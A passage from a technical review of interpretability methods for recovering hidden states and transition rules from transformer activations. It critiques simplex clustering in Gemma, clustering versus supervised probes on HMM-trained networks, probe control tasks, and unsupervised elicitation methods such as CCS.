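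The comparison with null clusters, five passes against none, is also weaker than it looks. About 29 per cent of the time, three clusters picked at random from the 16 would include none of the five that passed. (A table caption in the paper lists one null cluster as passing, but the figures, abstract and conclusion all give none.) Two of the null clusters have about twice as many features as the largest priority cluster, so the single-feature baseline has more features to choose from and the test is harder to pass. Null clusters of matching size would be a fairer control, and there could easily be dozens of them, since the clustering produces hundreds of clusters per run.

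The very small p-values, below 10⁻¹⁴ near the vertices, don't remove this uncertainty. They are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, but all 50 predictions come from the same contexts and coordinates. They show that the advantage is consistent across tokens within a cluster. For testing whether simplex-shaped clusters pass more often than others, the relevant sample size is the number of clusters.

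By contrast, two null clusters have higher KL ratios than 12 of the 13 priority clusters. In 512_181, forecasts near different vertices differ only about 4 per cent more than forecasts near the same vertex. The exception among the priority clusters is 768_140, with a ratio of 1.987, but the coordinates beat the best single feature on only 20 per cent of its tokens. Levinson suggests that it encodes a distinction that one feature already captures well.

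### Steering and meaning

Levinson also tried to change what Gemma writes by adding a vector pointing towards a chosen vertex to the residual stream. Some runs added the vector at a single position, and others added it over several tokens or the whole continuation. An evaluator then judged which vertex the resulting text resembled. Each cluster's score comes from its best combination of settings.

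Cluster 768_596 had the highest score, at 0.419, but the null cluster 512_138 came second with 0.358, ahead of the seven other priority clusters that Levinson scored. The eight priority clusters averaged about 0.28 and the three null clusters 0.26. On this evidence, pushing towards a simplex vertex is hardly more effective in priority clusters than in null ones.

Levinson emphasizes that 768_596 is the only cluster for which prediction and steering agree, but it is also the only one of the five passing clusters with a steering score. The other four did not qualify for one. Cluster 512_181 was excluded because the evaluator recognized unsteered text from at least one vertex less than 15 per cent of the time. By that rule, 768_596 should arguably have been excluded too, since the evaluator recognized text from its third vertex only 6.9 per cent of the time. Steering between its first two vertices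 worked better, with an accuracy of 0.667 in one direction and 0.429 in the other.

A language model described these two vertices as third-person and first-person writing, and the third as second-person or instructional writing. The existing descriptions of the features that dominate the three vertices are quite different, referring to code, charitable donations and conversational phrases. Both sets of labels are automatic guesses from examples, and their disagreement makes it hard to say what hidden state the cluster could represent.

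Nearly four fifths of the near-vertex contexts for 768_596, or 8,258 of 10,536, lie near the third vertex. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex, a default position with no clear meaning. Ray and colleagues' work on mixed sources suggests one way this could happen. In their cones, the tip represents near-certainty that a source is inactive. A cone over a line between two states has three corners, so AANet would wrongly count the tip as a third state. If the third vertex is such a tip, the cluster's total activity should be close to zero there, which would be easy to check.

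The strongest predictive cluster, 512_181, is even harder to interpret. One vertex is labeled as content words, another as function words, and the third as either technical terms or prepositions. Whether the current word is a noun or a preposition affects what comes next, but a model can get that information from the word itself without inferring a hidden state. Levinson acknowledges that correlated surface features could explain the results. A regression that controls for the current token would show how much the coordinates add to the prediction.

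### Replications and newer methods

No replication or direct follow-up appears to have been published by early December 2026. Levinson tested one layer of one model and released the code, so repeating the search on neighboring layers would be a natural first step. A simplex that represents a persistent belief should probably appear in more than one layer, though its vertices might change between layers.

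Newer methods could improve the first step. Bhalla and colleagues group features by fitting an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets. For each pair of features, it estimates how much one being active raises or lowers the chance that the other is active, after accounting for all the other features:

```
P(s) ∝ exp( Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i )
```

Here s_i is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, h_i accounts for how often the feature is active overall, and J_ij is the direct link between features i and j. Features that jointly span a shape tend to have positive links, while features that tile it have negative ones because activity in one region excludes activity in another. Either pattern can be used to identify a group, so this method could find the three corner features of a belief triangle even if their directions were unrelated.

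In Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered groups of features for temperature, color and political bias without labels. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This is uncertainty that the text describes, and there is no evidence that it reflects the model's own uncertainty about a hidden state. Bhalla and colleagues warn that grouping features afterwards is unreliable because many features belong to more than one shape.

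Another approach is to look for subspaces with several dimensions from the start, rather than single directions. Goodfire has proposed block-sparse featurizers, which do this and recover known shapes in artificial data much more faithfully than an SAE does. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also learns subspaces directly, and reports that clustering SAE features produced clusters of very uneven size. Neither method is specific to simplices, so a search for beliefs would still need the later steps.

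Levinson proposes building datasets in which the hidden variable is known, so that researchers can check the coordinates directly. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* did something similar with its ring of eight states, but used a supervised probe. Running Levinson's method on that network would test the method on realistic text in which the hidden variable is known.

### From a shape to a transition rule

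Levinson's method treats each context separately. It gives vertices and positions but no rule for moving from one position to the next, so even a real belief simplex would provide only part of an HMM. That rule could be estimated from consecutive tokens in the same text. The following procedure is a suggestion based on the belief update and doesn't come from Levinson.

Suppose the coordinates are b before token z arrives and b′ afterwards, and the model had given z a probability of p. For exact beliefs, the update rule can be rearranged as

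```
p b′ = b T^(z)
```

Every occurrence of z then gives linear equations for the entries of T^(z), which least squares can solve. In the first Mess3 example, a belief of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) after a 1, which had a probability of 0.163. Multiplying the new belief by this probability gives a left side of about (0.058, 0.097, 0.008), and so three equations for nine unknown entries. Two more occurrences of the same symbol are enough to find all nine, as long as the three starting beliefs don't lie on a line.

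This won't work directly for Gemma. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, many of them rare, and the probability of a token depends on much more than one hidden state. It is simpler to start by averaging over the next token. For exact beliefs, the average of b′ is b T, where T is the ordinary transition matrix. Regressing the new coordinates on the old ones would estimate T, which has only six free numbers for three states. The estimated entries should be nonnegative, and each row should sum to 1. Coordinates that only mark the kind of document would give a matrix close to the identity, because the kind of document rarely changes.

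The regression would also test for surface features. Coordinates that record only the current token would move to the same position whenever the next token is "the", while a belief's new position should still depend on its previous one. For 512_181, this could show whether the distinction between content and function words involves any memory.

Errors in the coordinates would distort the estimate by making the rows of T look more alike than they are, so the influence of the current state would seem to fade too quickly. AANet can also bend the space, so its coordinates may not follow a linear rule even if the underlying beliefs do. A researcher who wants the transitions as well as the vertices would do better to fit the simplex with a linear map.

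## Comparing unsupervised recovery with supervised probing

Levinson had no list of true states to compare with the simplices found in Gemma. In a network trained on a known HMM, a researcher can run an unsupervised method and a supervised probe on the same activations and score both against the true states. Abdullah X does this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*. The figures below come from the October 2026 revision, because the first version, from May 2026, had different experiments.

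### Clusters and probes on the same networks

Each HMM in the benchmark has four hidden states and six visible symbols. Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers on its output until they predicted the next symbol to within 0.02 nats of an optimal observer. The benchmark has five networks at each of three levels of observability, which is how much a symbol reveals about the state. For an observer who starts with no information, seeing the first symbol once raises the probability of the first state from 25 per cent to 83 at the easy level, 60 at medium and 35 at hard.

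The unsupervised method groups activations into four clusters with k-means and estimates a transition matrix by counting moves between clusters in held-out sequences. Transition KL measures how far the rows of this matrix are from those of the true matrix. The supervised method is a probe trained to predict the true state.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| State accuracy, clustering | 0.491 | 0.432 | 0.291 |
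| State accuracy, probe | 0.551 | 0.512 | 0.370 |
| State accuracy, optimal observer | 0.557 | 0.517 | 0.380 |
| Transition KL, clustering | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition KL, clustering on SAE features | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Transitions better than from an untrained network? | no | yes, in all five networks | no |

The optimal observer's accuracy looks low for the easy level. If the four states were equally common, guessing which state emitted a symbol from that symbol alone would be right about 76 per cent of the time. The figures therefore probably refer to guessing the state that the process has just moved to, before it emits a symbol. If so, many of the errors come from the randomness of the move, and no method could avoid them.

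The probe comes close to the optimal observer at every level, and clustering is six to eight percentage points behind the probe. This gap matters more at the harder levels, where even the optimal observer improves less on chance. If the four states are equally common, random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. Clustering then achieves 79 per cent of the optimal observer's improvement over chance at the easy level, 68 per cent at medium and 32 per cent at hard, while the probe achieves 98, 98 and 92 per cent.

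So the information is still in the activations at the hard level, but the activations don't form four separate groups. Belief geometry would predict this, because when each symbol gives little information about the state, most beliefs stay near the middle of the simplex. K-means still divides the points into four clusters because k was set to four.

### From clusters to transitions

Transitions are harder to recover than states, because every labelling error can look like a jump. Suppose a two-state process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step, and a clustering labels each step correctly 76 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two consecutive labels will then agree only 61 per cent of the time, so the process will seem to jump about four times as often as it does. Treating the cluster labels as the noisy symbols of an HMM and fitting it with Baum–Welch, instead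 of counting transitions directly, could reduce this bias.

Abdullah X compared the recovered transitions with two controls, one that shuffles the order of the recovered states and one that uses random states. Clustering did much better than both at the easy level and somewhat better at medium. At the hard level it only matched the random states. A second set of 15 networks, trained on HMMs with a cyclic transition matrix, gave similar results:

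| Cyclic transition matrix | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition KL, clustering | 0.158 | 0.324 | 0.466 |
| Transition KL, shuffled order | 0.441 | 0.465 | 0.486 |
| Transition KL, random states | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Gain from knowing the current cluster (nats) | 0.0898 | 0.0187 | 0.0008 |

Random states make every transition look about equally likely. At the hard level, the recovered matrix was therefore worse than assuming equal probabilities. It still slightly beat the shuffled control, so a researcher who ran only that control might have reported a weak success.

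The last row compares two ways of predicting the next cluster on held-out data. One uses only how common each cluster is, and the other also uses the current cluster. The difference almost disappears at the hard level, as it did with the original transition matrix. Unlike transition KL, this measure can be computed without knowing the true states, so researchers can also use it on language models.

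Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the raw activations made no real difference at the easy level and gave worse transitions at the other two levels. Abdullah X tried only one SAE, with a design fixed in advance, so a different SAE might do better.

### What an untrained network already provides

Shuffling the clusters tests whether their order matters, but can't show that training produced them. For the October revision, Abdullah X also ran the clustering on transformers with random weights. At the easy level, the transition matrices from the untrained networks were roughly as good as those from the trained ones. Training didn't help at the hard level either. The medium level was the only one where every trained network did better than its untrained counterpart.

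The likely reason is that an untrained transformer still carries a vector for the current token, so k-means can group positions by token. At the easy level, the token usually identifies the state, so grouping by token gives roughly the right transitions. At the medium level, guessing the state from the token alone would be right only about 58 per cent of the time (again assuming equally common states), so a network that has learned to combine several symbols has an advantage. Running the same procedure on the tokens themselves would test this explanation.

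Probes have the same problem, as the high R² for beliefs in the untrained network at the easy level showed. Random attention weights still mix vectors from earlier positions into the stream, and a linear probe can pick out the recent symbols. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a related result for recurrent networks that predict an environment. The researchers added a training term that rewards the network when a linear probe can read certain features of the environment. Features outside this term were easier to read from the trained network than from an untrained one only when the term had a weight of 64.

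However, in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, the probe's root mean square error for the Bloch Walk fell by more than 80 per cent during training.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies report different measures. If the root mean square error falls by 80 per cent, the unexplained variance falls to one twenty-fifth. An untrained R² of 0.9 would then rise to 0.996, which looks like a small change. The untrained R² also depends on the process, and was only 0.45 for the mixture of two Mess3 sources. Researchers can't assume that an untrained control will give a similar result for a new process, and they should report the error as well as R².

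*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a more general explanation for why probes can score well on untrained networks. With enough random nonlinear features of an input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of that input. In the paper's simulation, the input depended on two hidden coordinates, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide.

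They suggest also running the regression in reverse, to predict the activations from the hidden quantities. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that these quantities explain. In networks 1,024 units wide, it was about 0.2 without training, and 0.99 after training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. After training without weight decay, it was 0.78, although the ordinary R² was 1.000 in both trained networks.

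The reverse score has a ceiling because quantities that vary in r dimensions can't explain more of the variance than the first r principal components do. Mess3 beliefs vary in two dimensions, so in the transformer whose first two components explain 77 per cent of the variance, the reverse R² for beliefs can't exceed 0.77. Dividing the score by its ceiling makes it easier to compare across networks.

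Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained image models. A linear probe for object positions had an R² of 0.88 on one of them, DINOv3, and 0.33 on an untrained version. But the untrained score doubled to 0.66 when they chose the probe's regularization penalty by cross-validation, because a fixed penalty is harsher on low-variance features. An untrained control is fair only if the researcher tunes the probe for it. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the untrained one.

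A network can represent a quantity and still have a low reverse score. A language model probably uses only a small part of its activations to represent any one hidden variable, so even a real belief representation would score low. On two standard image datasets, the factors were easier to read from the pretrained model than from the untrained one, yet the pretrained model had the lower reverse score.

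### Donor swaps and state forcing

None of these controls tests whether the network uses the states. To test this, Abdullah X replaced an activation with a donor activation recorded in another sequence and measured how much the network's forecast changed. If the network uses the states, the forecast should barely change when the donor comes from the same state and change substantially when it comes from a different one.

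At the easy level, the change was 0.236 nats when the donor came from a different state and 0.009 nats when it came from the same state. At the medium level, the changes were 0.080 and 0.007 nats. At the hard level, a donor from a different state still had about three times the effect of one from the same state, but its effect was only 0.003 nats.

The easy result might again depend on the latest symbol, since activations from different states usually follow different symbols. A stricter test would use donor activations that share the latest symbol but differ in state.

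State forcing replaces the activation with a cluster's average. Abdullah X then compares the new forecast with the exact forecast for an HMM known to be in the corresponding state. At the easy and medium levels, the right cluster's average worked better than a wrong cluster's. At the hard level, the right average reduced the KL divergence from 0.0393 to 0.0223, but a wrong cluster's average reduced it almost as much, to 0.0228, so the reduction alone doesn't show that state forcing succeeded.

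One reason is that the states are so similar at the hard level. The KL divergence between the symbol probabilities of the first and fourth states is 1.42 nats at the easy level and 0.023 at the hard level. At the hard level, any roughly average forecast is therefore close to the target for every state. An average activation may also be unlike any activation the network normally produces. Donor swaps avoid that problem because every donor is a real activation. Both tests changed the network at only one place and one position in the sequence.

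### Control tasks for probes

Researchers can also test a probe by keeping the trained network and changing the labels. Shai and colleagues shuffled the labels in their Mess3 experiment, but this control is easy to pass because a linear probe has far too few coefficients to memorize tens of thousands of unrelated labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a harder control for probes that read a word's part of speech. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed at this task by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

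On ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, a linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags. A small neural network used as a probe was 97.3 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on random tags. It was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity also helped distinguish trained from untrained networks. Linear probes were 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent accurate on an untrained network, so accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing. But selectivity, which is calculated using the control task, was 31.4 points for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 points for the untrained network.

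One could apply the same idea to beliefs by assigning a random point in the simplex to each possible string of the last three symbols. Mess3 has only 27 such strings, and a probe on a 64-dimensional residual stream might fit all of them. If it did, a high R² for the real beliefs might show only that the activations encode the last three symbols. To show more than that, the probe would need to distinguish contexts that end in the same three symbols but imply different beliefs.

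*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that accuracy on a control task depends on how clearly the activations encode each word's identity, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. Its prompt-based probe was 74.5 per cent accurate on random tags, which would make it look unselective, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The influence of the activations is less of a problem for research on beliefs, because part of the aim is to find out whether the activations encode only recent symbols.

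*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the chain will succeed. Patching succeeds more often for early positions, so one control shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. A probe that has learned only the position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels. Their average advantage in AUROC, a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 on a LLaMA model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

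For a claim about transitions, an even better control is a network that has learned everything except the transition rule. Jerpelea used one in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A probe on it identified the current state correctly 52 per cent of the time, not far below the 57.7 per cent for the network trained on the ring. A probe also beat chance on a network trained on text with no planted variable, because the eight directions occur in ordinary text. Comparison with an untrained network would not have revealed either effect and would have overstated how much the ring explained.

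### The most prominent feature

Abdullah X's networks have little to represent besides the HMM, recent symbols, and position. A language model represents many things at once, and an unsupervised method has no labels to specify which of them the researcher wants to find.

Research on whether language models know that a statement is true ran into this problem earlier. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. It takes one activation for a question answered "yes" and another for the same question answered "no", and turns each into a probability that the answer is true. Training minimizes

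```
[ p(yes) + p(no) − 1 ]²  +  min( p(yes), p(no) )²
```

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency and confidence conditions. For example, if half the questions end in "banana", a probe can set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for those questions and do the reverse for the rest. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0. Whether a search finds this solution or the truth depends on which is easier to read from the activations.

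They then ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using prompts that asked whether a movie review was positive or negative and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. PCA and k-means found the added word instead of the sentiment, and CCS did so from many of its random starting points. When the prompt instead included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, the methods found whether that opinion was positive. A supervised classifier still worked well on the same activations, which shows that they contained the sentiment.

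Hidden states have to meet stricter conditions, because they should follow a transition rule and help predict later tokens. This would rule out a random word at the end of a prompt. But topic, language and speaker all persist and affect what comes next, so a method looking for one hidden state could find another equally real one. Someone cataloging whatever the network tracks may not mind, but this is a serious problem for someone looking for a particular variable, especially a weak one. Jerpelea's planted variable contributed only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, which Jerpelea suggests is a reason the ring was so hard to see.

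More recent methods haven't solved this problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of them on Llama 3.1 models. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly every method followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Probes trained with labels on an easier task had the same problem. Combining many probes sometimes helped, but not reliably.

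They also found that when at least 99 per cent of the unlabelled training examples were safe computer commands, no method that used those examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at detecting malicious commands. K-means has a similar weakness with rare hidden states, because splitting a common state often reduces its error more than giving a rare state its own cluster.

A feature can also be too obscure to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than random guessing, because nothing in the model connects the sun with quality.

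Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people most need unsupervised methods where they have no labels to check the results. Research on hidden states has an advantage here because a proposed state and transition rule predict what comes next, so a researcher can test them on new text without labels. This test can't show that the researcher found the intended state, but it can expose a set of clusters that predicts nothing.

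### Choosing a method

Methods described as unsupervised often get some help from labels. Abdullah X's benchmark uses labels to match clusters to states, but this matters mainly for scoring, because renaming the states doesn't change the transition rule. Knowing the true number of states is a bigger advantage, and nobody knows that number for ordinary text. Canavan and colleagues also use labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe means "true".

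A probe is better when a researcher already has a specific generator in mind, and it also shows how much information a clustering has missed. Unsupervised methods can suggest states or rules that nobody has proposed, though Lu and Bowman's search still needs a family of generators to start from.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What it can miss | Checks to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
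| Linear probe | Activations and a known generator | How accurately one can read the generator's beliefs | Variables nobody defined; whether the network uses the beliefs | Untrained network with its own tuned penalty; control task on recent symbols; reverse regression; intervention |
| Search for a generator | Activations, symbols and a family of generators | The best-fitting generator in that family | Generators outside the family; different HMMs that produce the same data | Same search on an untrained network; comparison of forecasts; fit to tokens alone |
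| HMM fitted to tokens | Symbols and a number of states | Transition and symbol probabilities for the data | Shortcuts that the network takes | Several starting points; prediction of held-out text |
| Clustering and counting | Activations and a number of clusters | Discrete states and a transition matrix | Degrees of uncertainty; rare or weak states | Shuffled order; untrained network; clustering by token alone; donor swaps with the same latest symbol |
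| Switching dynamical system | Activations from long traces, a way to shorten them and a number of regimes | Regimes and an equation of motion for each | What the regimes mean; smooth motion that only looks like switching | Simulated traces from a single linear model; comparison within the same part of the trace; forecasts from past steps only |
| Simplex fitting | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | Possible corners and each context's position among them | The transition rule; shapes without corners | Nearest-corner labels as a baseline; control clusters of the same size; regression that includes the current token |
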